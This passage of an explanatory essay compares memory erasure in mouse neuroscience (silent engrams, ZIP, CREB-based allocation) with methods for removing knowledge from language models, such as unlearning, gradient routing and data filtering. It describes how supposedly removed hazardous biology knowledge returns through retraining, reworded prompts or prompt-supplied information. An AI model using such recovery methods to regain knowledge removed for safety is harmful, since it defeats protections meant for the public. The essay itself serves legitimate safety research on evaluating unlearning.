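3. If the model still gives the fact, search the remaining components in the same way.

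*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar search. The researchers removed the circuit they had found for animacy (whether something is a living being) from four models and searched again. They found no compact backup in any of the models, but note that they could have missed a larger, more widely spread one. The procedure can also miss a route that shares components with the first. If one route needs heads A and C and another needs B and C, removing the first disables both. The researcher should therefore also remove A and C separately.

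Finding two different circuits doesn't prove that a model has two copies of the knowledge. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that searches using different inputs can find circuits that look different but are functionally interchangeable. Removing the circuits separately and then together shows whether either circuit is enough on its own.

Combined ablations need matched controls, as single ones do. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies them to pairs and groups of blocks in a vision model, and finds that compensation depends on what the blocks compute, not just on the size of the disturbance. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the main heads in damage and depth. Removing those sets did not reveal the backups.

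## Testing whether knowledge is erased or only out of reach

A memory may remain even if a researcher blocks every route to it that they can find and recall stops. In 2015 Susumu Tonegawa's group found a fear memory in mice that seemed to have forgotten it. As in their 2012 work on using light to trigger recall, the researchers labelled dentate gyrus cells while the mice learned to fear box B. Immediately after training, they injected ten mice with salt water and eight with anisomycin, a drug that temporarily stops cells from making new proteins. According to the standard theory, a new memory needs new proteins to become permanent.

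| Test | Mice given salt water | Mice given anisomycin |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1: box B, no light | Froze | Froze much less |
| Day 2: harmless box A, light on and off | Froze when the light was on | Froze about as much when the light was on |
| Day 3: box B, no light | Froze | Still froze much less |

Mice that had visited box B without a shock did not freeze in response to light, whichever injection they received (four mice per group). The amnesic mice must therefore have kept some link between box B and fear. Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio (2016), in *Rehebbilitating Memory*, agree that the result contradicts the standard theory but explain the amnesia differently.

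The question of whether a lost memory is erased or only out of reach is much older than the method for testing it. *Forgetting, Reminding, and Remembering* quotes an early writer on amnesia who thought that an injury might erase a memory or leave it intact but impossible to revive. The writer concluded, "We are not in a position to decide between these two hypotheses."

### Silent engrams

*Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia* calls an engram silent if light can activate it and produce full recall but natural cues can't. Tonegawa's group found that in mice given anisomycin, the labelled cells lacked the stronger synapses and extra spines that learning normally produces, but kept their preferential connections to labelled cells in CA3. The group proposed that the pattern of connections stores the memory, and that strong synapses allow natural cues to reach it. MIT News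 reports that silent engrams last at least a week, and that a protein that stimulates synapse formation can make them respond to natural cues again.

Roy, Arons and colleagues (2016), in *Memory retrieval by activating engram cells in mouse models of early Alzheimer's disease*, found the same pattern without an amnesia drug. Their mice carried human mutations linked to the disease. At seven months old, the mice remembered to fear a box an hour after training but not a day later. Shining light on the labelled cells made these mice freeze as much as normal mice did (nine per group), but even repeated sessions of light did not restore their response to the box itself.

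The researchers then used rapid pulses of light to strengthen the synapses through which the dentate gyrus receives signals from entorhinal cortex cells that had been active during learning. The entorhinal cortex is the dentate gyrus's main source of input. The number of spines on the labelled cells returned to normal, and the mice again froze in the feared box without the light on. The effect lasted at least six days after training. Normal mice froze about 49% of the time and untreated Alzheimer's mice about 20%. Strengthening a much larger, unselected set of inputs did not help, and killing the labelled cells after a successful treatment reduced freezing again.

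Nine-month-old mice of the same strain had already forgotten the box an hour after training. Roy and colleagues take this as a sign that the mice had not formed the memory properly. The same poor score a day after training can therefore have different causes at different ages.

Researchers have found hidden memories after other kinds of forgetting. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* describes mice that learned a fear at 17 days old and later forgot it, as young mammals usually do. At 63 days old, they froze when light activated the cells labelled in infancy, while mice that had received no shocks did not. In *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation*, light restored a mouse's memory of another mouse, and the effect lasted at least two days.

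Extinction is a more familiar case, in which an animal gradually stops freezing at a tone that once came before a shock but now repeatedly sounds without one. The fear can return with time, in a different room, or after a shock that the tone did not precede. None of these could reteach the animal that the tone predicts a shock, so the original learning must have survived. Josselyn and Tonegawa suggest that extinction may partly silence the engram. The animal may also have learned that the tone is now safe, and this newer memory may compete with the old one. Similarly, training a language model to refuse certain questions teaches it a new response but may leave the knowledge needed to answer them intact.

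### Disagreements about the silent engram

Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio accept that the memory survives in the amnesic animal but doubt that weak synapses make it unreachable. They note that anisomycin can also cause amnesia when an animal receives it just after recalling an older memory. By then the synapses have already grown stronger, and they think the drug is unlikely to reverse this. They also cite experiments in which a second dose shortly before the test brought the memory back, although the first dose should have prevented the synapses from strengthening. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that recall needs strengthened synapses. In their view, the animal's drugged state becomes part of the memory, and the animal later fails to recall the memory because that state is missing.

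Hardt and Sossin (2020), in *Terminological and Epistemological Issues in Current Memory Research*, raise the more basic objection that researchers who activate labelled cells have shown that they can control behaviour, not that they have evoked a memory. They share other researchers' doubts about freezing and unnatural firing, and add that light activates all the labelled cells, whereas natural recall reactivates a much smaller share. This is a fair criticism of experiments that measure only freezing under light, but it has less force against Roy and colleagues' treatment, after which mice responded to the feared box without any light. The treatment also restored the mice's memory of an object's location, which the researchers measured by how much the mice explored an object in a new place.

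The Alzheimer's mice raise further doubts. Zakaib, in *Memory Retrieval, Not Storage, Hinders Mouse Models of Alzheimer's*, reports a suggestion that these mice store memories weakly, so that only strong stimulation can evoke them. A commenter on the research website Alzforum objects that the mice do not model early Alzheimer's disease, because patients at that stage are already losing neurons. Guglielmo, Di Nardo and colleagues (2025), in *Chemogenetic manipulation of learning-tagged neurons is sufficient to rescue progressive memory deficits*, achieved a similar rescue in another strain using a drug instead of light. But according to *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration*, a 2026 review, light stimulation also changes the excitability of nearby unlabelled neurons, which could explain some of the improvement.

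The label is another reason for caution, because it records which cells were active in box B. When the experimenter activates those cells with light, he or she supplies a step that the amnesic mouse can't take by itself, from seeing the box to activating the right cells. The experiment is good evidence that the link from the cells to fear survived, but not that the link from the box to the cells did. The drug may have erased one part of the engram and spared another. The same caution applies to Roy and colleagues' treatment, which depended on a label to find the synapses that needed strengthening.

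The closest equivalent in a language model is the single direction that Jang and colleagues added to recover the capitals of invented countries. The direction, like the light, contained no answers, so the capitals must have been in the weights.

### The drug that seemed to erase memories

For several years, neuroscientists thought they had a drug that could erase established memories. Synapses active during an experience can stay stronger long afterwards, an effect called long-term potentiation. *Enhance, delete, incept* describes the theory that an enzyme called PKMζ keeps these synapses strong, and that the drug ZIP removes memories by blocking it. Rats that had learned to avoid a place seemed to lose the memory permanently when researchers injected ZIP into the hippocampus a day later. In another part of the cortex, ZIP removed a learned aversion to a taste. A defective form of the enzyme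 also blocked taste aversions there, while extra normal enzyme strengthened them.

The theory predicts that ZIP will have no effect in an animal without PKMζ. Volk, Bachman and colleagues (2013), in *PKM-ζ is not required for hippocampal synaptic plasticity, learning and memory*, tested this in mice that lacked the gene for PKMζ. The mice had normal long-term potentiation and learned normally in several tasks, and ZIP still reversed the potentiation. According to *Inhibition of PKC disrupts addiction-related memory*, ZIP also made mice without the gene lose their preference for a place where they had received cocaine. Richard Huganir, who led Volk's study, concluded in Alzforum's *Memory Molecule to Relinquish Star Status?* that ZIP does not affect memory through PKMζ.

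Defenders of PKMζ's role in memory replied that mutant mice born without the enzyme might rely on a substitute. *Compensation for PKMζ in long-term potentiation and spatial long-term memory* supports this reply. A short genetic strand that stops cells from making PKMζ blocked lasting potentiation and spatial memory in normal mice but not in the mutants. A drug against a related enzyme, PKCι/λ, blocked them in the mutants but not in normal mice. ZIP blocked the action of both enzymes, which could explain why it worked in both kinds of mice. The normal mice therefore seem to have needed PKMζ, although the mutants could do without it.

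ZIP's effect may not depend on either enzyme. In *Cationic peptides erase memories by removing synaptic AMPA receptors through endophilin-mediated endocytosis*, Stokes, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) noticed that six of ZIP's 13 amino acids carry a positive charge. They tested other positively charged peptides, including one with an unrelated sequence. All of them made cells pull in AMPA receptors, the proteins through which many synapses receive signals, and peptides with more charge had a larger effect. Adding a negatively charged substance to cancel the charge stopped cells from pulling in the receptors.

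The finding also casts doubt on a common control, a scrambled version of ZIP with the same building blocks in a different order. Stokes and colleagues found that the scrambled version removed receptors too, and *Zeta Inhibitory Peptide attenuates learning and memory* reports that it weakened a cocaine-related memory. Other studies had found it harmless. But if it does affect memory, comparing ZIP with it will hide part of ZIP's effect, and plain fluid is the safer comparison.

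A comment on Alzforum defends ZIP as unusually specific because it removes memories between one day and three months old without affecting short-term memory, new learning or ordinary signalling. But Stokes and colleagues found that the charged molecules mainly removed receptors that neurons had added when their synapses grew stronger, so ZIP could be selective without acting on PKMζ. The case for PKMζ now depends more on other evidence, and *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory* (2026) argues that a protein called KIBRA holds the enzyme at the right synapses.

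ZIP may not erase memories, whatever it acts on. It weakens synapses that learning had strengthened. But mice given anisomycin, which prevents that strengthening, still had a memory that light could activate, so an animal that fails a memory test after a ZIP injection may also have a silent engram.

A similar check would be useful for a method that supposedly removes a fact from a language model by changing particular weights. A researcher could apply the method to a model whose corresponding weights are known to hold nothing about the fact. If the fact still disappears from the model's answers, the method must work some other way.

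### Why damaged networks recover items they have not practised

Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski reported in 1986 that when they retrained a damaged artificial neural network on some of the items it had learned, it also improved on others. In 1987, Hinton and David Plaut reported that after new learning had disrupted a network's older associations, practising some of them restored the rest.

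A network with three weights can show how this happens. Its answer to question A is *s* + *a*, and its answer to question B is *s* + *b*, so both answers depend on *s*. The correct answers are 5 for A and 1 for B.

| State of the network | *s* | *a* | *b* | Answer to A | Answer to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 2 | 3 | −1 | 5 | 1 |
| Damaged: *s* set to 0 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Damaged, then retrained on A alone | 1 | 4 | −1 | 5 | 0 |
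| Never trained | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never trained, then trained on A alone | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

After the damage, both answers are 2 too low. Training on A divides the correction equally between the shared weight *s* and *a*, because each contributes equally to the answer. The increase in *s* also halves the error on B, although the network has not practised B. Practising *n* items restores *n*/(*n* + 1) of the loss in *s*, so nine items would leave the answer to B only 0.2 too low. The network that had never learned B gets no closer to the right answer to B when it trains on A.

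If the damage had instead set *b* to 0, the number it held would be lost. Practising A would change nothing, because the answer to A would still be right. So when an item recovers without being practised, it is a sign that the damage affected something the items share and left the information specific to each item intact.

### How unlearning methods work

Most unlearning methods keep training the same weights towards a different goal. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested three of these methods in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

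- **Gradient difference** makes the model worse at predicting the text to forget and keeps it good at predicting other text. It minimises −*L*(forget) + *αL*(retain), where *L* is the model's error on each set and *α* sets how much the other text matters.
- **RMU** (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) disturbs the activations in some layers when a prompt concerns the unwanted subject, and keeps them close to normal for other prompts.
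- **Training on wrong answers** teaches the model several false answers to each question.

Another approach, from 2023, estimates how a model would continue a text if it had never read the *Harry Potter* books, then trains the model to continue it that way. Kwon and colleagues' method, by contrast, needs no further training.

None of the training goals requires the model to lose the information. Training stops making large changes once the outputs are right, and the easiest way to produce those outputs may be a small change that affects many facts together, like the change to *s*. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which knowledge of *Harry Potter* returned when researchers changed only the format of their questions.

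### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger define removal through a question whose answer nobody could work out. The World Health Organization dates from 1948, but it could as easily have been founded in 1949. If an unlearning method has really removed the date, the weights it produces should be no different, apart from chance, from those it would have produced in a world where the answer was 1949. In symbols,

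*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

where *θ* stands for the trained weights, *U*(*θ*) for the weights after unlearning, and *Y* for the right answer. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so the researchers use a practical test. They apply an unlearning method to a collection of facts, retrain the model on four fifths of them, and ask about the remaining fifth. They compare the score with that of the original model after the same retraining:

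recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

The facts must be independent, meaning that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others. Suppose a developer removes everything about the Eiffel Tower from a model, and a tester retrains the model on the statement that the tower stands beside the Seine. If the model's output then places the tower in Paris, the model may have inferred this from the river. But retraining on the dates of other events can't teach a model when the World Health Organization began, so if that date returns, it must have come from the weights. Independence also solves the problem with labelled cells, because the retraining data contain no record of the missing fact.

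The researchers used random birth years for invented people to check whether the facts were independent, meaning that learning some would not help a model guess the others. They took a model that had never seen these people, trained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest with four-option multiple-choice questions. Its best score was 31.2%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

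They then tried the three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, using facts the model had learned in its original training. The facts were the years of major 20th-century events and the answers to general exam questions and to questions about hazardous subjects. They considered only versions that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other questions. After retraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%.

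The recovery rate makes recovery look slightly better than it was, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the unlearned model would have regained 27.8 of the 35 points above chance, or 79%. Most of the information would still have been in the model. Retraining brought back much of the model's knowledge of the dates even when RMU unlearning was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%. In 2026, Boglioni and colleagues' attacks on planted personal details showed that newer methods still have this weakness.

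The result was different for the random birth years, which the model had learned in a short extra round of training. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%, which is not much better than guessing for a model that once answered nearly every question correctly. Deeb and Roger suspect that a short round of training makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, although they tested only one such dataset. Many unlearning benchmarks, including the one with invented authors that Kwon and colleagues used, add their facts in this way, so they may overstate how thoroughly a method removes ordinary knowledge.

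The researchers also checked that their test could find knowledge they knew was present. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on birth years, until the model answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then applied unlearning to only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first. Accuracy fell to 35% on the people chosen for unlearning and stayed at 82% on others. Retraining brought accuracy on the chosen people back to 83%.

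A high recovery rate is strong evidence that a method hid the facts, but a low rate does not prove that the method erased them. In the three-weight network, unlearning might add a weight that cancels *b* and affects nothing else. Practising A would not change this weight, so the answer to B would not return even though *b* kept its value. A method that hid every fact separately could pass the test in the same way. The test also can't be used for a skill such as programming, because the parts of such a skill are not independent.

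A simpler approach is to retrain a model on the removed facts themselves and measure the savings. This requires a control model that never learned the facts, to show how quickly they can be learned from scratch. A general knowledge of history makes new dates easier to learn, so fast relearning alone is not enough to show that the dates were already there. Slow relearning can also mislead, because some removal methods are designed to make a model hard to retrain. When Deeb and Roger examined one such method, a more careful search for suitable training settings recovered the knowledge.

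### Distillation into a new network

Unlearning modifies weights that already contain the unwanted knowledge, and some of that knowledge may survive. Distillation avoids this by training a new network, with random starting weights, to imitate the unlearned model's outputs, so it can learn only what those outputs reveal.

Bruce Lee and colleagues reported in 2025 that unlearning became much harder to reverse when they trained a new network to imitate the unlearned model. When they instead trained a model that had the unwanted knowledge to imitate one that had never had it, a little further training brought the knowledge back. Two models can therefore behave almost identically while only one of them retains the knowledge. Because training a complete new network takes a lot of computation, the researchers also tried adding random noise to the unlearned model's weights before the imitation stage.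 More noise made the removal more robust but required more training to repair the model.

Distillation can still pass on information about the removed facts if the unlearned model's wrong answers depend on the right ones. The damaged three-weight network answers 3 and −1, each 2 too low. A new network trained to copy those answers would also recover part of B after practising A. To prevent this, the unlearned model's outputs need to carry no information about the removed facts.

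### Four levels of evidence

Claims that a model has lost some knowledge can rest on very different tests. The table arranges them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Result | What it supports | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| **Not stated:** the model does not give the fact when asked directly | Ordinary users will seldom see it | The model refuses to answer, or needs another wording |
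| **Not elicited by varied tests:** rewording, translation, multiple choice and partial answers also fail | The fact is hard to obtain by prompting | A prompt that nobody tried would work, or a small change to the weights would restore the fact |
| **Not readable from activations:** a classifier trained on the model's activations can't identify the right answer | The model does not represent the answer in a form the classifier can detect | The weights hold the fact, but the prompts do not activate it |
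| **No savings on relearning:** the model relearns the fact no faster than a control that never had it, and retraining on independent facts does not bring it back | The fact is probably gone from the weights | The method hid each fact separately, or made the model harder to train |

The mice given anisomycin would pass only a test of the first kind, since they stopped responding to the box but still responded to light. Thompson's rabbits that trained with the interpositus switched off met the strictest standard, because that training did not help them learn any faster afterwards.

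A model can pass one of the stricter tests and still fail an easier one. Deeb and Roger note that after a model is treated with RMU, classifiers fail to find the removed knowledge in its activations, but carefully written prompts can still extract it. A developer therefore has to run all four kinds of test.

The evidence needed depends on the purpose. The first two levels may be enough for an outdated fact, such as the name of a former prime minister. If a company lets anyone download a model's weights, it needs the fourth level to support a claim that it has removed dangerous knowledge, because users can retrain the model themselves.

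Even then, a test that finds no savings may be too small to detect a little surviving knowledge. Each of Deeb and Roger's scores is based on 314 answers and has a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points. If one fact in 20 had survived and the model guessed the rest, its score would rise only from 25% to about 29%, which a test of that size could not reliably detect.

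## Choosing in advance where knowledge is stored

One of the clearest memory erasures in neuroscience came in 2009, when Sheena Josselyn's group killed selected amygdala cells in mice and the mice stopped fearing a tone. Before the mice learned that fear, the researchers had made certain neurons more likely to store it, so they did not have to search for the memory afterward. Developers of language models can do something similar by controlling which weights learn about a subject during training, then deleting those weights.

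### How neurons join a memory

When a mouse learns that a tone comes before a shock, about 70% of neurons in the lateral amygdala probably receive the relevant signals, but only about a quarter change their connections. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2013) reviews research on memory allocation, the process that determines which neurons join a memory trace. According to Josselyn and Tonegawa, neurons compete to join, and the more excitable ones, which fire more readily to the same input, tend to win.

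CREB, a protein that controls the activity of genes, makes neurons more excitable. Josselyn (2010) recalls in *Continuing the search for the engram* that, in an early experiment in rats, raising CREB in only about 15% of lateral amygdala neurons clearly improved memory after weak training. The result was puzzling, and she suspected that these few neurons were outcompeting their neighbours.

Jin-Hee Han, Josselyn and colleagues tested this idea in 2007. They used a virus to add the CREB gene to 10–20% of lateral amygdala neurons, then trained mice to fear a tone. Mice with a genetic shortage of CREB usually fail this task, but those given the virus froze as much as normal mice. The researchers then identified which neurons had just been active by looking for newly made RNA from *Arc*, a gene that neural activity switches on.

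| Neurons that received the virus | Likelihood of *Arc* activity, compared with neighbours |
|---|---|
| Extra CREB, in normal mice | About 3 times as high |
| Extra CREB, in mice short of CREB | About 10 times as high |
| A defective form that blocks normal CREB | About one twelfth |

Extra CREB did not switch on *Arc* without training or testing, so the neurons must have been active during the task. The experiments show that CREB can bias the competition, but Kim and colleagues point out that the experiments do not show whether natural differences in CREB determine which neurons join an ordinary memory.

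### Killing the chosen neurons

Han and colleagues used this bias in their 2009 experiment:

1. They used mice with a gene for the diphtheria toxin receptor, which mouse cells normally lack in working form. The gene stays off until an enzyme called Cre removes a piece of DNA that blocks it.
2. They injected a virus carrying the genes for CREB and Cre into the lateral amygdala. The infected neurons became more likely to join a memory and also became sensitive to the toxin.
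3. Three days later, they trained the mice to fear a tone.
4. They injected diphtheria toxin, which killed the infected neurons.
5. They played the tone again 2, 5 and 12 days after the injection.

The mice froze little in all three tests, although the toxin had killed fewer than 15% of the neurons in the lateral amygdala. Control mice received a virus with Cre but without CREB, so they lost a similar number of neurons at random and still feared the tone. *Selective erasure of a fear memory* (2009) concludes that the lasting loss "suggests that the memory was permanently erased".

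In other controls, the researchers killed the high-CREB neurons before training, and the mice still learned normally, so learning did not require those neurons. When the researchers added CREB to neurons only after training and then killed them, the memory survived. This is strong evidence that the neurons mattered because they had extra CREB while the mouse was learning. The toxin also stops protein production, which might have disturbed a memory that the mouse had just recalled, so the researchers gave some mice the toxin without testing them first. These mice also lost the memory.

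The 2007 figures give a rough idea of how much of the trace died. If 15% of the neurons had extra CREB and each was three times as likely as its neighbours to join, the infected neurons made up this share of the trace:

(0.15 × 3) / (0.15 × 3 + 0.85) = 35%

Killing random neurons would have removed only 15% of the trace. By this estimate, about two thirds of the trace's neurons survived in the mice that lost the memory, although the dead ones may have contributed more than their share. Josselyn accepts that learning may leave a broader trace in the amygdala, or several traces across the brain.

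The mice could learn to fear the tone again, but Josselyn reports only how much they froze after retraining, not how quickly they relearned. One pairing of tone and shock can produce a strong fear, so any faster relearning due to a surviving part of the trace would have been hard to detect. The experiment therefore shows a lasting loss of recall, but not that every part of the trace was gone.

A related experiment from Alcino Silva's laboratory shows why the repeated tests were important. According to *The first two decades of CREB-memory research*, the laboratory used a drug to silence neurons that had extra CREB, instead of killing them. The mice recalled the fear less well while the neurons were silent, but they recalled it normally when tested without the drug.

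### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every passage of text can change almost every weight in a language model. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a method that blocks or reduces some of the gradients (the ∂*L*/∂*w* terms in a training step) depending on the text. In simplified form, the factor *m*, which freezes a weight when it is 0, now varies with the text:

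*w* ← *w* − *η* *m*(*w*, *x*) (∂*L*/∂*w*)

Here *m*(*w*, *x*) sets how much text *x* can change weight *w*. Their version applies this control to the error signal as it travels back through the model's activations.

They tested it on a small model that learned from children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They wanted a model that could predict the other stories but not these.

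1. **Expand.** They added extra neurons to some layers of an untrained model.
2. **Route.** They trained the model on all the stories. For selected words in the forest stories, they reduced learning in the original neurons of those layers, or even reversed it, so that the extra neurons did most of the learning. All the neurons still helped to make predictions.
3. **Ablate.** They deleted the extra neurons, then briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

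The researchers then left some forest stories unlabelled and treated them as ordinary text. Removing the labelled stories before training worked poorly because the model could still learn from the unlabelled ones. Gradient routing removed more of the unwanted ability than this filtering did whenever any labels were missing.

Cloud and colleagues explain this with an effect they call absorption. Once the extra neurons help to predict words about forests, they also help with unlabelled forest stories, which leaves less error for other neurons to learn from. Extra CREB gives some neurons in the brain a similar head start. In another model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one entry of the running vector, and that entry also became associated with words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento".

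Gradient routing worsened performance on the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed. When every forest story had a label, leaving those stories out of training gave the strongest resistance to relearning. After Cloud and colleagues adjusted for gradient routing's general damage, the method resisted relearning only about as well as RMU, the unlearning method that disturbs activations.

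They also routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion weights. The table shows how much the model's error increased.

| Stage | Hazardous biology text | General educational text |
|---|---|---|
| After deleting the neurons | 1.687 | 1.939 |
| After brief repair on general text and retraining on two biology documents | 0.182 | 0.032 |

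The deletion at first harmed performance on general text more than on biology, so the neurons had not been used only for virology. The final difference is evidence of selective removal, but the error on biology was only about 7% higher than before the deletion.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere (2025) changed the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* to reduce this kind of damage. They trained a 254-million-weight model on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer for that knowledge.

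| Training text | Weights used to predict it | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other subjects | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. The training described in the second row of the table prepares the model for this, because it is done without those weights. Only a tenth of the non-biology articles were in that row. The researchers treated the rest as unlabelled, and some of those probably contained biology, because each article had only one subject label.

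Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with models trained on filtered data, from which unwanted text had been left out. A weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, while a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The masked model was worse at predicting biology than either filtered model, and it kept more of the related subjects than the strictly filtered one. It performed slightly worse than an ordinary model on general text, a drop the researchers estimated was equivalent to losing about 5% to 6% of the training computation.

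They then trained each model on biology until its error matched that of a model with no removal:

| Method | Training steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The masked model took seven times as long to relearn as the model treated with RMU. It also had a small advantage over the weak filter, but part of this may come from its worse general performance. When the researchers compared models that were equally good at general text, this advantage disappeared in the later stages of retraining.

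In a smaller test, they measured how much information from unlabelled text leaked into the other weights. They trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, and then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. The unlabelled text contained 144 million tokens, but after the deletion the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the information had leaked. Larger models leaked less, but the largest in this test had only 64 million weights.

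None of these models was capable enough to be tested for dangerous abilities. The researchers measured how well each model predicted text, which is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone than a failed attempt to extract it.

### Memorization sinks

Restricting where a model learns something does not guarantee that those weights can be removed without harming the rest of the model. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) wanted to stop models from reciting passages that appear many times in their training data. They first tried a strict version of gradient masking, in which repeated passages changed only a reserved set of neurons and all other text changed only the rest. The model learned general language less well, partly because most of its neurons could learn nothing from the repeated passages. Deleting the reserved neurons reduced its general language ability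 further, because the other neurons had learned while the reserved ones were active and had come to depend on them.

Shilov and colleagues' method avoids much of this problem by letting unlabelled text change every weight and by switching off the reserved weights for some of the training. Ghosal and colleagues found another solution:

1. They made most feed-forward neurons available to all text and set aside the rest as a pool. In their small-scale tests, the pool contained 30% of the neurons.
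2. They gave each passage an identifying number that always switched on the same part of the pool, again about 30%.
3. They trained the model normally, so each passage could change the shared neurons as well as its own part of the pool.
4. They deleted the whole pool.

General features of language help predict many passages, so the shared neurons keep learning them. The exact wording of one passage helps predict only that passage, and training on other text tends to overwrite it in the shared neurons. The passage's own part of the pool stays off during training on most other passages, so the wording can build up there.

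After the deletion, models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights still predicted new text about as well as ordinarily trained ones. The deletion closed at least half of the gap in error between repeated passages and new text, so some memorisation may remain. Ghosal and colleagues have not tested whether a determined attacker could extract it.

The developer has to recognise repeats of the same passage, but doesn't have to know in advance which passages are sensitive. The method still worked when 10% of the repeats had the wrong number, but much less well when half did. It also targets exact wording, so a model might still learn a fact that appears in many differently worded passages.

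### Removable modules

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. Each subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, has its own added module, which a developer can switch off for most users and leave on for trusted ones. The researchers tested models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, reports that deleting a module removed the model's ability in that subject about as well as never training on the subject's data, without reducing general performance. The models also resisted relearning about as well as models trained on filtered data.

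An earlier version of the method put trusted users at a disadvantage. The abstract of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* gives that version's efficiency on the removable subjects as 30%, which suggests that an ordinary model could have learned them equally well with less than a third of the computation. Anthropic has not used the method in its production models.

*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* adds that developers could monitor when a model uses dangerous knowledge, because a particular module would become active. This would work only if the knowledge is confined to that module.

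### Leaving the data out

Data filtering is simpler, because a model can't store text it was never trained on. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering resisted later retraining better than unlearning did.

It is hard to decide which text to leave out of the training data. O'Brien's classifier for hazardous biology caught 98% of the text it was meant to find, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and it removed more than 8% of the training data. A classifier that flagged less text would keep more harmless text but miss more hazardous text. Gradient routing makes missed text less of a problem, because the reserved weights can absorb some of what the model learns from it.

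Neither method protects against someone who puts the missing information in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found this weakness in filtered models, and Shilov and colleagues expect it in their own.

### Separate tables and adapters

Another option is to store knowledge outside the main network. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a step in this direction, a module called Engram from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At each position, the module uses the last few tokens to look up rows in a large table of learned vectors. A gate multiplies the result by a number between 0 and 1, depending on how well the result fits the context, and the module adds the scaled result to the running vector.

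A developer could find the rows for "Eiffel Tower" and set them to zero, but that would not necessarily remove the tower's location from the model. The feed-forward blocks and attention layers learn from the same text and may also store it. A description such as "the iron tower by the Seine" would use other rows. The table also seems to do more than supply facts. Adding it to a model with 27 billion weights raised the model's score on a test of general reasoning by 5.0 points, compared with 3.4 on a test of knowledge.

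Unrelated phrases can also share a row. DeepSeek's method reduces a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%, which still leaves nearly 10 billion possible pairs of tokens. In a single table of 10 million rows, about 1,000 pairs would share each row, although most never occur in real text. The module looks up each phrase in several tables, so two phrases rarely share all their rows, but deleting one could still partly damage others.

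Deleting a row therefore does not show that the model has lost a fact. A researcher would still have to test the model with other wordings and check for savings, as with any other unlearning method.

Removal is cleaner if the main network never changes. Stepanyants, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical mechanics of episodic memory in LLMs*, study models that store each new sequence of events in its own small adapter, which they compare to an engram in the hippocampus. The adapted matrix is

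*W* = *W*₀ + *UV*ᵀ

where *W*₀ is the original matrix, which stays fixed, and *U* and *V* are the adapter's much smaller matrices. Deleting the adapter restores *W*₀ exactly. This removes everything that the model learned from that sequence, provided that no other adapter learned it too. It can't remove anything that was already in *W*₀. Deleting a document from an external database has the same limit.

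### What a developer has to know before training

Except for memorization sinks, methods that reserve weights during the main training require the developer to choose in advance what to make removable. Developers can easily choose virology in advance, but a person may ask a company to erase their address years after training. Josselyn's group could also plan ahead, choosing both the neurons and the memory before the mouse heard the tone.

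A broad subject can also be hard to separate from useful knowledge. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. They hope gradient routing can isolate a narrower dangerous ability than filtering can, but accept that removing it may unavoidably harm related abilities. If the developer keeps the related knowledge, a capable model may work out some of what is missing.

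A method that has to start with untrained weights can't be used on models that are already trained. Shilov and colleagues mention an approach by Schoepf and colleagues (2025) that moves unwanted knowledge into newly added neurons after training. This works only if the old weights lose the knowledge, so it needs the same tests as any other unlearning method.
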